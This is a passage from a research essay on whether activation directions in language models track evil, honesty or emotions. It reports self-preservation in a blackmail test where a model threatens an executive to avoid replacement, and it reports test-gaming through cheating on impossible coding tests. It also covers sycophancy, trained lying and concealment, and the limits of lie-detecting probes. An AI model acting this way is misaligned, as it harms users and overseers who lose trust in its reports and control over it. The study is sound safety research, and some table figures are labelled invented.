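### Rival labels for the evil direction

| Label | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Evil | Steering brings out crime and a wish for control in unrelated conversations | It doesn't increase every kind of misconduct, and the harm is often theatrical |
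| Villainous character | Persona jailbreaks and villains' words activate feature 10 | Other features that cause misalignment represent no obvious character |
| Sarcasm or toxicity | Several of the ten strongest features respond to sarcasm | Sarcasm features and the toxic persona have different effects |
| Departure from the Assistant | Restoring features of the Assistant reduces misalignment | Departing from the Assistant isn't always harmful |
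| Recklessness | Directions built from reckless prompts cause misalignment | A wish to rule the world isn't carelessness |

Some of the evidence that misconduct involves a departure from the Assistant persona is strong. Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning weakened features related to refusals, empathy and being an assistant. Strengthening one of these, labelled "Assistant role-claims", cut the share of misaligned answers from 22.9% to 1.7% in a Llama-3.1-8B model fine-tuned on bad medical advice. But a model that moves away from the Assistant could move toward almost any character. On Lu and colleagues' Assistant Axis, for instance, angels lay about as far from the Assistant as demons did.

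To study recklessness, Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B read the same answers twice, once with a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once as carefully cautious. Because the answers were the same, the differences in activations reflected only how the prompt described the speaker. The differences for four subject areas, including medicine and code, occupied much the same small region of activation space. About 82% of that region lay outside a similar region built from contrasts in writing style.

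Keeping activations out of the region throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while doing the same with a random region had no effect. Adding the region's activity to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. Nadaf tested only one model, and the method also stopped that model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it may have prevented misalignment simply by blocking what the fine-tuning was meant to teach. Still, a prompt that asked only for recklessness gave researchers a way to produce behaviour that others call evil.

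### Tests that could choose between them

Researchers could begin by measuring the direction's activity on texts that separate cruelty from a villain's manner. The figures below are invented.

| Text | Activity if "evil" is right | Activity if "villainous manner" is right |
|---|---|---|
| A tyrant gloats about starving a city | 9 | 9 |
| A calm memo plans to withhold medicine from prisoners | 8 | 2 |
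| A pantomime villain threatens to steal a cake | 2 | 8 |
| A recipe for soup | 0 | 0 |

Researchers could then steer a model along this direction during a routine task where harm could go unnoticed, such as tidying files when it could delete a user's only backup. If "evil" is the right word for the direction, the model should do this kind of damage more often, even when it doesn't talk like a villain. They should also steer the model toward a harmless character far from the Assistant, such as a bard, and compare the results. If steering toward the bard causes as many deleted backups, the direction mostly represents a departure from the Assistant.

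To separate evil from recklessness, researchers could tell the model about the danger and let it undo the damage without giving anything up. A reckless adviser would usually repair the damage, but a malicious one would have no reason to. "Reckless" is therefore the better word if steered models repair the damage whenever someone points it out, while "evil" is more accurate, at least for that direction in that model, if they leave the damage or hide it.

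## Whether honesty directions track honesty, truth or something else

A model that deletes a user's only backup and then hides the loss is dishonest, whether it is evil or just reckless. Developers want to detect dishonesty from a model's activations, and researchers have been building probes for truth and honesty since at least 2022. But the label "honesty" is easy to misapply because four different properties usually occur together.

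Suppose a model writes that the capital of Australia is Canberra. The statement is true, which is a fact about Australia. The model may also treat the statement as true, meaning that it relies on it elsewhere, for instance when a user asks where to visit the Australian parliament. If so, its answer is sincere, because it is saying what it treats as true. The model may also be disposed to give sincere answers even when a lie would serve it better, and only this disposition is the trait that people call honesty.

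### A sincere mistake

| The model's answer | Is it true? | Does the model treat it as true? | Is it sincere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It says Canberra and treats Canberra as the capital | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It says Sydney and treats Sydney as the capital | No | Yes | Yes |
| It says Sydney and treats Canberra as the capital | No | No | No |
| It says Canberra and treats Sydney as the capital | Yes | No | No |

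If a model treats Sydney as Australia's capital, answering "Sydney" is a sincere mistake, while answering "Canberra" is an attempted lie that happens to be true.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 80 are correct and sincere, 10 are sincere mistakes and 10 are lies. A perfect detector of false statements would flag the mistakes and the lies, while a perfect detector of lies would flag only the lies. If someone checked the lie detector against an answer key, it would seem to have missed half of the false statements, although it had flagged every lie and nothing else.

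*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) says that earlier honesty tests often confused a model's lack of knowledge with deception. Models can also be wrong about themselves. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B whether it had a hidden objective. It answered yes, although nobody had trained it to have one, so the answer may be a mistake rather than a lie.

To avoid this problem, researchers usually keep only the questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to lie, as Vennemeyer and colleagues did for sycophancy. But this also removes sincere mistakes, the cases that would show whether a probe tracks the truth or what the model treats as true.

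### The early search for truth and honesty

In 2022, Burns and colleagues tried to find out what a model believes without telling their probe which statements were true. Their method relied mainly on coherence, according to *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024). Exactly one of a claim and its negation is true, so a probe that reads beliefs should give them probabilities that add up to 1. Researchers can check this even for a claim that nobody can settle, such as that the Milky Way has an even number of stars.

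But many other properties are coherent too. If you tossed a coin to choose between each claim and its negation, and gave the winner a probability of 1 and the loser 0, every pair would add up to 1. A probe can find only properties that the activations record, but these may well include something like "most Westerners believe this", which passes the same test. Herrmann and Levinstein make this objection and report that Farquhar and colleagues made a similar one in 2023.

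Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on statements labelled true or false. The probes were over 80% accurate on a set of common facts. But the training statements contained no negations, and when Levinstein and Herrmann tested the probes on negated statements, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after they trained the probes on other negated sentences. They concluded that the probes had not found the models' beliefs.

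The best-known honesty direction comes from representation engineering, a 2023 method by Zou and colleagues. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build it. Researchers take true scientific facts and place each one after an instruction to be honest and again after an instruction to be untruthful. They subtract the activations and find the main axis of the differences. The two versions differ in the instruction and in whether the sentence obeys it, because a true sentence disobeys an instruction to be untruthful. Since every sentence is true, the direction can't represent a difference between true and false sentences. The model hasn't chosen to lie either, because the researchers supplied the sentences.

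Also in 2023, Marks and Tegmark looked for a direction that separates true statements from false ones. According to Herrmann and Levinstein, they tested whether a model uses this direction by asking it whether a statement such as "Paris is in France" was true and shifting its activations from the "true" side to the "false" side. If the model's answers got worse, it was probably relying on the direction. But Marks and Tegmark also found that the direction could differ between positive and negative statements about the same cities.

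### What a belief-like representation requires

Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four conditions for calling something inside a model a representation of belief. Each can hold to a greater or lesser degree.

| Condition | What it requires | How truth directions do |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct verdicts on subjects where the model should know the answers | Very well on simple facts |
| Coherence | Opposite verdicts on a claim and its negation, and the same verdict on a rephrasing | Badly in early layers, better in the middle ones |
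| Uniformity | One way of reading beliefs that works for every subject | Well for some kinds of truth and badly for others |
| Use | The model relies on the representation when it writes | Some evidence, with small effects |

The clearest evidence on coherence comes from *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026). They trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". The probes from layer 4 onward separated true statements of this kind from false ones almost perfectly. But on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0 on the ranking measure used for the sycophancy probes, where 0.5 is guessing, which means they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. Probes from the middle layers did not make this error.

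A direction found using only positive sentences can misclassify negated ones. Suppose the first entry of an activation is 1 if the city and country in a sentence match and −1 if they don't, and the second is 1 for a positive sentence and −1 for a negated one. True positive sentences are then at (1, 1) and false ones at (−1, 1), so the difference of means is (2, 0). But a true negated sentence is at (−1, −1), so this direction gives it a negative score, as it does false positive sentences. If researchers use equal numbers of true and false sentences of both kinds, the true and false averages are both (0, 0). No direction in these two numbers separates true sentences from false ones. A direction can do so only after a later layer combines them into a third number that records whether the whole sentence is true.

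Poulis and colleagues' measurements fit this account. At layer 7, a direction that reverses for negated sentences explained about 38% of the truth-related variation, and a direction that works for both negated and non-negated sentences explained about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about a third, and in later layers the direction that works for both dominated. Probes for arithmetic, and for claims that require counting several cities, became accurate only in later layers, and their directions stabilized less.

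Even a direction that met all four conditions would show only what the model treats as true. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs help a model deceive as much as they help it tell the truth.

### Is there one direction for truth?

Baez and colleagues list four studies from 2022 and 2023 that support a single representation for all kinds of truth, and two more recent ones that found different representations for different kinds. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) adds some support for a single representation. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on simple factual statements did better on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, than probes trained on MMLU itself.

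*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tested five kinds of truth in Llama 3.3 70B, including definitions, facts about fictional worlds and judgments about ethical behaviour. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others, but they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to match the user's. A probe trained on all the data did well everywhere, which the researchers took as evidence that a general truth direction exists.

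However, a general probe can work even if the model has no general truth variable, just as a single sycophancy vector can work even if agreement and praise have separate causes. The researchers suggest that their general direction could be a combination of more specific ones.

Their steering results weakly support the same conclusion. They steered Llama 3.1 8B and measured, on a logarithmic scale, how much more probability it gave to the right answer to a factual question than to a wrong one. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are too small to change many answers. The questions also tested only factual knowledge, while the general direction included information about sycophancy.

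The study also gives a reason not to infer separate kinds of truth from a low cosine similarity. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 5) from the earlier steering example have a cosine similarity of about 0.20. If they were probes, and the first entry of the activations typically varied by 10 and the second by 0.1, they would rank statements almost identically, because the second entry would barely affect their scores. The researchers therefore weighted each direction by how much the activations vary along it, which raises the similarity in this example to 0.999. The weighted measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one dataset worked on another, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity.

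In another dataset, the researchers told the model to "pretend you're a dishonest person" and followed this with true and false statements. They labeled the true statements as lies because those statements went against the user's request. A probe trained on these labels scored about 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds of truth. A true statement that the model treats as true isn't a lie in the usual sense, so this dataset measures whether statements do what the user expects, a fifth property that can be mistaken for honesty.

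### Honesty or obedience?

Von Klinski and colleagues tested whether eight earlier probes for truth, lying and deception detect obedience rather than honesty. They used questions such as "What is 7 + 6?" with an instruction to answer in square brackets, and compared a correct answer in the wrong brackets with a wrong answer in the right ones. A truth probe should rank (13) above [11]. Seven of the probes scored below 0.4, so they usually ranked the wrong but obedient answer higher. The eighth scored 0.956, but it seemed to work backwards, since it scored 0 on another of the tests.

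They also gave three models 15 characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They defined a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's default belief, which is what it consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no reason to lie. In one version of the test, true answers followed the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and false ones followed a character prompt such as "You are a staunch flat-earther". A probe could do well on this version by recognising the prompt, so in the other version true and false answers both followed the character prompt. The table shows scores for Llama 3.3 70B.

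| What the researchers trained the probe on | Different prompts | Same prompt | Brackets test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues' honesty contrast | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.07 |
| A similar contrast, with a classifier | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| True and false statements given as the model's replies | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Von Klinski and colleagues' new examples | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

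The honesty direction's score of 0.07 on the brackets test fits the way it was built, from true sentences that obey one instruction and disobey the other. The new probe did better because its training examples included prompts that ordered the model to give wrong answers, so the obedient answer was false. The researchers say its perfect score on the brackets test is unsurprising, since they designed the examples to remove such confusions. Its score of 0.98 on the characters is more impressive, because its training included no such characters.

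The researchers trained the best detector in their study on answers labelled by whether they were factually correct, so it measures truth rather than honesty and ignores the model's instructions. It would flag a flat-earther's lines even if the user had asked for a scene in a play, though most people wouldn't say that an actor lies when he speaks his lines. The researchers chose these labels because false claims can mislead users whatever the model's reason for making them, which is sensible for a safety tool.

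### Lies that models learned to tell

Most of the lies in these studies come from models told to lie or to play a part. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether detectors also work on lies a model has learned in training. They first instructed 31 open models to answer trivia questions honestly or falsely. Then they trained 13 models to hide something. One of these models reasons privately that the user is a woman, uses feminine word endings when translating the user's sentences into French, and denies knowing the user's gender when asked.

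They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it passes. A probe trained on true facts placed after honest and deceptive instructions had a median score of 0.85 on the instructed lies but 0.52 on the learned ones, close to guessing. A probe on the model's answer to "Did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the private reasoning scored 0.82 on the learned lies, partly because the researchers had kept only lies where that reasoning revealed the lying model's belief.

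The probe that fell to 0.52 may still partly separate lies from honest answers. Its score for ranking lies above honest answers fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, and that score doesn't depend on the threshold for flagging a lie. The threshold matters a lot in this work. When Cooney and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment that had reported catching 96% of lies, they could reproduce the figure only by copying an apparent mistake in how the original code set the threshold. With the mistake corrected, the probe caught 73.2%.

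The two probes also seem to fail for different reasons. The probe trained on facts was still at chance when the researchers instructed an ordinary model to hide the user's gender, so it couldn't detect this kind of lie whether the model was trained or instructed to tell it. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the instructed model, so training probably caused its failure on the trained one.

Results like these depend on knowing when a model is lying, but showing that it believes the opposite of what it says is already a kind of lie detection. Cooney and colleagues therefore tested whether a model's hidden belief affected its answers to new questions. Their models based on Qwen 3.6 27B assumed the gender they had been trained to assume in 78% of cases, and those based on Qwen 3.5 27B did so in 60%. The researchers found little evidence that most earlier models trained to deceive held the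 beliefs they supposedly concealed, so some of the earlier successes and failures of lie detectors may have little to do with lying.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) avoids part of this problem by studying models that already censor some subjects, so the researchers didn't have to create the lies. It reports that probes detect the lies effectively with little compute, though asking the censored model to classify its own answer also works well.

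### When a lie and an honest answer use the same words

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) studied models that claim not to know the answers to dangerous questions. Some of these claims are lies, because the model gives the right answer when asked in other ways. For Llama 3.3 70B, 125 of the 139 lies were denials of knowledge. A rule that flagged every denial would have scored 0.92 without using activations.

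To remove this clue, the researchers compared 78 lies and 112 honest replies that all read "I do not know the answer." They tested directions built from role-play, such as the average activation for deceptive characters minus the average for honest ones, a method that builds on *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* In Llama and Qwen, the main role-play directions separated the lies from the honest replies no better than random directions did. In Gemma they reached only the edge of the random range, and in Mistral one clearly beat it. The directions seem to respond mostly to how a denial sounds.

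The researchers then built a "knowledge direction" without using examples of the model lying. They chose 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, and followed every one with the same denial. Because the reply was identical, it can't explain the difference between the two sets of activations. This direction separated lies from honest denials in two models and narrowly in a third, but not in the fourth. The questions still differed in style, and a program given only the text could tell the two sets apart 95% of the time. When the researchers matched the questions more closely, the program's accuracy fell to 86%, and the new direction still passed all the tests they had set in advance.

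A knowledge direction doesn't represent lying, because it would be just as active if the model gave the correct answer. It detects lies only because the reply is a denial. Sincerity depends on whether what a model says matches what it treats as true, and the arithmetic is the same as for negated sentences. If one number represents what the model says and another represents what it treats as true, neither can identify a lie alone, and no weighted sum of the two can either. So a model could lie often without having an "honesty" variable. Researchers could still detect its lies by reading what it treats as true and comparing that with what it says.

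Lie detectors still perform poorly at realistic false-alarm rates. When Al Zami and colleagues allowed false alarms on only 1% of honest answers, all six detectors they compared caught fewer than half of the lies in every model.

### An experiment that separates honesty from truth and obedience

In a small steering test, Al Zami and colleagues found that their role-play direction made a model less likely to disclose a hidden fact. This suggests that the direction affects what the model will say, but doesn't show whether the direction represents honesty. Testing it on sincere mistakes, which are false but honest, could help settle that.

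Researchers could collect yes-or-no questions that a model reliably answers correctly and others that it reliably gets wrong. They would then tell the model to answer every question falsely and steer it with the supposed honesty direction.

| What the direction increases | Questions the model knows | Questions it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Fewer false answers | More false answers |
| Obedience | More false answers | Fewer false answers |
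| Accuracy | Fewer false answers | Fewer false answers, or no change |

When a model is told to answer falsely about subjects on which it is mistaken, obeying leads it to tell the truth by accident. Making the model more honest should therefore make it say more false things about those subjects, because it would state its mistaken beliefs.

Passing this test would still show only that the direction makes answers more sincere under one instruction. To call the model itself honest, researchers would have to measure how often it contradicts what it treats as true when it isn't being steered, across many subjects and with different reasons to lie. The results might vary too much for one word to describe the model. Cooney and colleagues trained the model with the secret about gender to lie about that subject, and expected it to answer honestly when asked whether it knew the user's age or hair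 colour. People would probably say it is keeping a secret, and few would call it a liar in general.

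## Whether a direction stands for a concept or for a state of the model

A direction that is active when a model keeps a secret may be just as active when the model reads a spy novel, so its activity alone doesn't show that the model is keeping a secret. Similarly, Emily Brontë must have thought hard about cruelty to write Heathcliff, but that doesn't mean she was cruel. Suppose someone had scanned her brain and found activity that occurred whenever she wrote a cruel scene. Stimulating it might have made Heathcliff crueler, but before calling it her own cruelty, we would want to know whether it also affected how she treated her sisters.

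Most trait directions have been shown only to track a trait in text and, when added, to put more of that trait into the text. A direction that stands for a concept would do the same. If a direction is part of how the model itself behaves, it should also be active when the model has not been asked to play a role. Its activity before an answer should predict what the model does, and changing it should change the model's choices as well as its wording. For a trait, this would have to hold across many conversations.

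The study of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes closest to running these tests. Emotions aren't traits, but the researchers found directions for them in much the same way as trait directions are found.

### How Anthropic built its emotion vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues took their 171 emotion vectors from stories that Claude wrote. They told it not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion indirectly. In one "calm" story, a cook hears that the head chef has suddenly retired and keeps chopping vegetables at a steady pace.

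The raw vectors also responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers recorded Claude's activations on emotionally neutral conversations and found the directions that accounted for half of the variation there. They removed the part of each emotion vector that lay along those directions. This can't remove content that occurs only in emotional stories, such as the quarrels in angry ones, and the researchers think the vectors probably still contain some.

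The vectors were arranged much as people arrange emotions. The main direction of variation ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism, and correlated at .81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. The second direction correlated at .66 with ratings of how intense they are. The researchers weren't surprised by this and expected much simpler systems to show something similar.

*World Properties without World Models* (2026) supports that suspicion. It repeated the story procedure for twelve emotions with static word vectors, which represent a word by the same numbers in every context. Averaging the vectors of the words in a story picked the right emotion 41% to 51% of the time, compared with about 8% for guessing. So researchers' ability to read an emotion from stories that never name it doesn't show that a model understands emotions better than a word list does.

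A test with a painkiller gives better evidence. The researchers wrote prompts in which a user said he had taken Tylenol for back pain, and they changed only the number of milligrams. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active just before Claude's reply and the "calm" vector became less active. Averaged word vectors would explain little of this shift, because only a number changes. In another version the user felt great and wanted more pills, yet at 8,000 milligrams the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers. Nobody in that conversation had expressed terror, so the vector was responding to the danger.

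### What the vectors change

The researchers next asked Claude to choose between activities, giving it every ordered pair of 64 activities, 4,032 in all. They converted its choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities tended to score higher when the "blissful" vector was more active as Claude read about them (a correlation of .71), and lower when the "hostile" vector was more active (−.74).

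They then steered Claude with a vector while it read half of the activities, and left it unsteered for the other half. The "blissful" vector raised the preference scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual chess rating scale, an activity that Claude had chosen half the time against a rival would be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 vectors, those that correlated most strongly with preference also shifted it most when added (r = .85).

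This shows that the vectors help determine which option Claude picks, but it is weaker evidence about Claude's own state. The researchers added the vector to the words describing the activity, so it may have made the activity look blissful without putting Claude in a blissful state.

The tests of misconduct avoid this problem, because the researchers steered throughout the task. In one scenario Claude plays Alex, an email assistant at a company. Alex learns that another system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, an early version of the model blackmailed the executive 22% of the time. (The released version hardly ever did, apparently because it could tell that the scenario was a test.)

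| Steering, at 5% of the usual size of an activation | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Toward "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Toward "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

The effect depended on the emotion. Steering toward either "happy" or "sad" lowered the rate, while strong steering toward "angry" made the assistant expose the affair to the whole company, so it lost its leverage.

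In seven programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass, Claude cheated in about 5% of attempts when steered strongly away from "desperate" and in about 70% when steered strongly toward it. Its reasoning often looked composed as it cheated. Steering away from "calm" also increased cheating, but with outbursts in capital letters.

The vectors affected sycophancy too. When a user claimed that his paintings predicted disasters, Claude normally suggested coincidence. Steered toward "loving", it told him that he had a profound gift. Steering toward "happy" and "calm" also increased sycophancy, while steering away from any of the three made Claude harsher. A developer who finds a vector that raises sycophancy may therefore have found one that represents affection.

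These results meet one condition for conduct, since the vectors changed what Claude did in a simulated job as well as how it wrote. The researchers call this "functional emotions", without claiming that Claude feels anything. They mean that Claude expresses itself and behaves as a person with the emotion might, and that internal representations of the emotion's concept cause this.

### Desperate, or short of options?

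Even if the vectors influence behavior, the emotion words may be the wrong names for them. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, suggests that Claude mainly represents the situations it is in, such as having few options left or being watched. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a vector built from stories about desperate people will partly capture the situation of running out of options. Steering with it would then affect behavior by changing how the model represents its situation.

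Peiris bases this on Anthropic's published report about a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. In that report, the "desperate" vector rose while the model was failing at a task and fell once it had found a way to complete it, even a dishonest one. In other tests, vectors for pleasant emotions made destructive actions more likely, while vectors for "paranoia" and "perfectionist" both made the model stop and reason. Peiris argues that the negative emotion and the personality trait have a careful, risk-aware situation in common.

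Parts of Peiris's argument are weaker. Peiris thinks that real desperation should have made Claude's cheating look desperate, but people in desperate trouble often write calm emails. Peiris also finds it odd that the hope and satisfaction vectors became more active as the model presented a wrong proof, but a student who hasn't noticed a mistake feels satisfied too.

The rival readings make different predictions. Anthropic's researchers used sparse autoencoder features, but apparently not emotion vectors, to study episodes in which the model hid what it had done. Peiris proposes measuring the emotion vectors in those episodes. If they stay flat while features for concealment are strongly active, the emotion vocabulary leaves out some of what matters for safety, and a developer who watched only for desperation would miss a model that was calmly hiding what it had done.

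### Whose emotion is it?

In the blackmail scenario, the "desperate" vector was active for both the executive's desperation and that of Alex, the character Claude played. It was active when Claude read an email in which the executive begged a colleague to keep quiet, and again when Claude, as Alex, worked out that seven minutes remained before the company restricted its access.

Sofroniew and colleagues studied this with dialogues in which a human and an AI assistant had different emotions. They found one set of vectors for the emotion of whoever is speaking and another, nearly at right angles to it, for the emotion of the other party. Neither set was specific to the assistant. The human's emotion during the human's turn had almost the same vector as the assistant's emotion during the assistant's turn, and renaming the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2" made little difference. The researchers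 can't rule out that their method missed a representation used only for Claude's own character, especially since they built the vectors from invented stories and dialogues.

Brontë's brain presumably distinguished her own anger from Heathcliff's. If Claude has only one set of machinery for everybody's emotions, a researcher can't tell from the vector alone whether it concerns Claude. Where in the text the vector is measured gives a better clue. The researchers measured the vectors at the end of the user's message and again at the last token before Claude's reply. The two measurements were only weakly related (r = .11), and the second predicted the emotional tone of the reply much better than the first (.87 against .59). By that point the vectors mostly reflected the answer Claude was about to give.

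This is good evidence that the model uses the vectors to prepare its own replies, but it would presumably use them in the same way to prepare a villain's dialogue.

### Passing states and lasting traits

Claude's emotion vectors mostly follow whichever emotion matters for the next stretch of text. If Claude writes a story about a grieving widow, they track her grief and may then go back to tracking Claude's usual manner. A woman who has just had terrible news, by contrast, stays sad while she reads a cheerful sentence.

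The researchers also looked for a lasting emotional state. They wrote dialogues that gave a character an emotion at the start and then had the character show it, hide it or talk about something else. A classifier trained on these dialogues picked the right emotion out of fifteen 39% to 83% of the time, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing. But the ordinary documents that activated the classifier most had little emotional content, so the classifier had probably learned quirks of the dialogues.

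A lasting state could still exist in some other form. Attention lets a model use earlier text at every step, so Claude could reconstruct an emotion each time it is needed. Similarly, a man with no memory could reread his diary before every sentence, and his friends might not notice his memory loss.

Traits last by definition, but they needn't be active all the time. An anxious person becomes anxious easily, but may be relaxed today. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) traces this distinction to Aristotle, who separated passing emotions from the stable dispositions that make up character. So the fact that Claude's vectors are active only briefly doesn't show that Claude has no traits. As with Chalmers's standing attitudes, the evidence for a trait would be how readily the vector becomes active when the model speaks for itself.

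Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude after pretraining with the finished assistant, measuring the same vectors just before each reply. The later training had made "gloomy", "brooding" and "reflective" more active and "playful", "exuberant" and "spiteful" less so. When a user called the model basically perfect, the earlier version said it was flattered, while the finished one said such praise made it "a bit uncomfortable". The changes in the vectors were nearly the same on neutral questions as on upsetting ones (r = .90), which is roughly what we would expect from a change of temperament.

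Researchers could make the same comparison for sycophancy. They could measure activation along a sycophancy direction just before several versions of a model reply to thousands of ordinary requests, then check whether the versions with higher averages flatter users more. This would connect the direction to a lasting difference between models, which steering one model can't do.

Zare would require more before saying that a system has character. The system would also need something at stake for itself, a history that changes it, and a model of itself that connects that history to its values. A robot with a failing battery has something at stake because it can't ignore the battery, whereas a chatbot can ignore a sentence about one. These requirements are reasonable for resentment or gratitude, which depend on remembering what somebody did, but they seem too strict for most trait words. We could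 call a man sycophantic if he flatters everyone he meets, even if he has no memory of yesterday.

### Directions that detect a trait and suppress it

The "desperate" vector is active in desperate passages, and adding it makes Claude act more desperately. Researchers who build trait directions usually assume that these two properties go together, but Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found many directions for which they don't.

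The researchers studied single attention heads in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B. The five concepts were truthfulness, refusal, wealth-seeking, myopia (preferring short-term gains) and corrigibility (accepting correction). For each head, they took the difference of means between answers that showed the concept and answers that didn't, and kept the directions that separated the two kinds of answer well. They then steered with each direction separately at more than 40 strengths. In all 15 combinations of model and concept, some directions reliably had the opposite of the expected effect. One direction in Qwen detected wealth-seeking answers almost perfectly (0.97, where 0.5 is guessing), yet adding more of it made the model favour such answers less.

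A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a later layer computes

output = 3a − 2b,

where a and b come from two heads, and a higher output makes wealth-seeking answers more likely. When a text is about seeking wealth, both heads give 1 and the output is 1. Otherwise both give 0 and the output is 0. Head b therefore detects the concept perfectly, but raising b alone from 0 to 1 changes the output to −2. Such a head would work as a brake. In the same way, someone who holds a candle under a thermostat makes the room colder.

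Torop and colleagues don't claim to know the mechanism, but they found that adding an inverted direction moved later heads toward the values they have when the concept is absent, even before the model generated any text. They used this shift to distinguish 45 inverted directions from 45 ordinary ones with 81% accuracy. When they also used it to decide which heads to steer in reverse, steering improved in 27 of 30 experiments. Steering Gemma to be less truthful by the standard method had raised its truthfulness score from 0.71 to 0.75. With the corrected signs, the score fell to 0.65.

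Tan and colleagues' reversals affected only some questions, whereas these directions work backwards on average. The 45 cases don't show how common the problem is, because the researchers picked the three strongest for each combination. Most trait directions also come from the residual stream, which adds up the output of many heads. Anyone who steers with a direction will soon notice if it works backwards.

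The risk is greater for a developer who only monitors. High activity along an accurate wealth-seeking probe might mean that the model is about to grab money, or that it has recognised wealth-seeking and is holding back. If the direction helps the model hold back, removing it to make the model safer would make it less safe.

### Is playing the part enough?

Sofroniew and colleagues reject the idea that their vectors are "just" character simulation, because a language model acts by producing the words and actions of a character, the assistant, so whatever it uses to model characters also determines what it does. Anthropic's summary of the study compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's feelings affect the performance.

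The comparison with Brontë then fails, because she had a life apart from her writing and Claude doesn't. If an AI agent playing a desperate assistant has access to a real email account, any threat it sends reaches a real person. Words such as "sycophantic" and "manipulative" describe conduct, so if a model played such a character in every conversation without being asked, it is hard to say what it would lack to fit the description. People may still disagree about whether the trait belongs to the model or to its character.

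Other words seem to require more than behavior. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, examines whether models have states that play the role of pleasure and displeasure, conscious or not. He argues that existing experiments don't distinguish these states from preferences, value judgments, role-play or attributing feelings to someone else. In one of these experiments, Ren and colleagues pasted two conversations into a model's context, as if it had taken part in them, and asked which had made it happier. The model could answer by working out which conversation a person would have enjoyed, or which went better for the user, even if neither conversation had affected it.

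The same doubt applies to Claude's preferences among the 64 activities. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) adds that Claude's emotion representations change its output but don't cause the shifts in attention, decision speed and motivation that emotions produce in animals.

These objections count most against words like "afraid" and "unhappy" and less against "honest" or "reckless". "Sycophancy" is in between, since some people use the word for a habit of agreeing and others for a wish to be liked.

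Researchers could test whether a cruelty direction stands for a concept or for a state of the model by giving a model two jobs in one session. The model would write a story about a cruel landlord, then tidy a user's files, which include the only copy of some family photographs. The researchers would steer toward cruelty only while the model wrote the story. If the landlord became nastier but the model deleted the photographs no more often than before, the direction would have behaved like a concept the model uses to write characters. If the model became more careless with the photographs, the cruelty would have spread from the character to the model's own work. Because the text of the nastier story might be enough to change what the model did next, researchers would also need sessions in which an unsteered model read that story before tidying the files.
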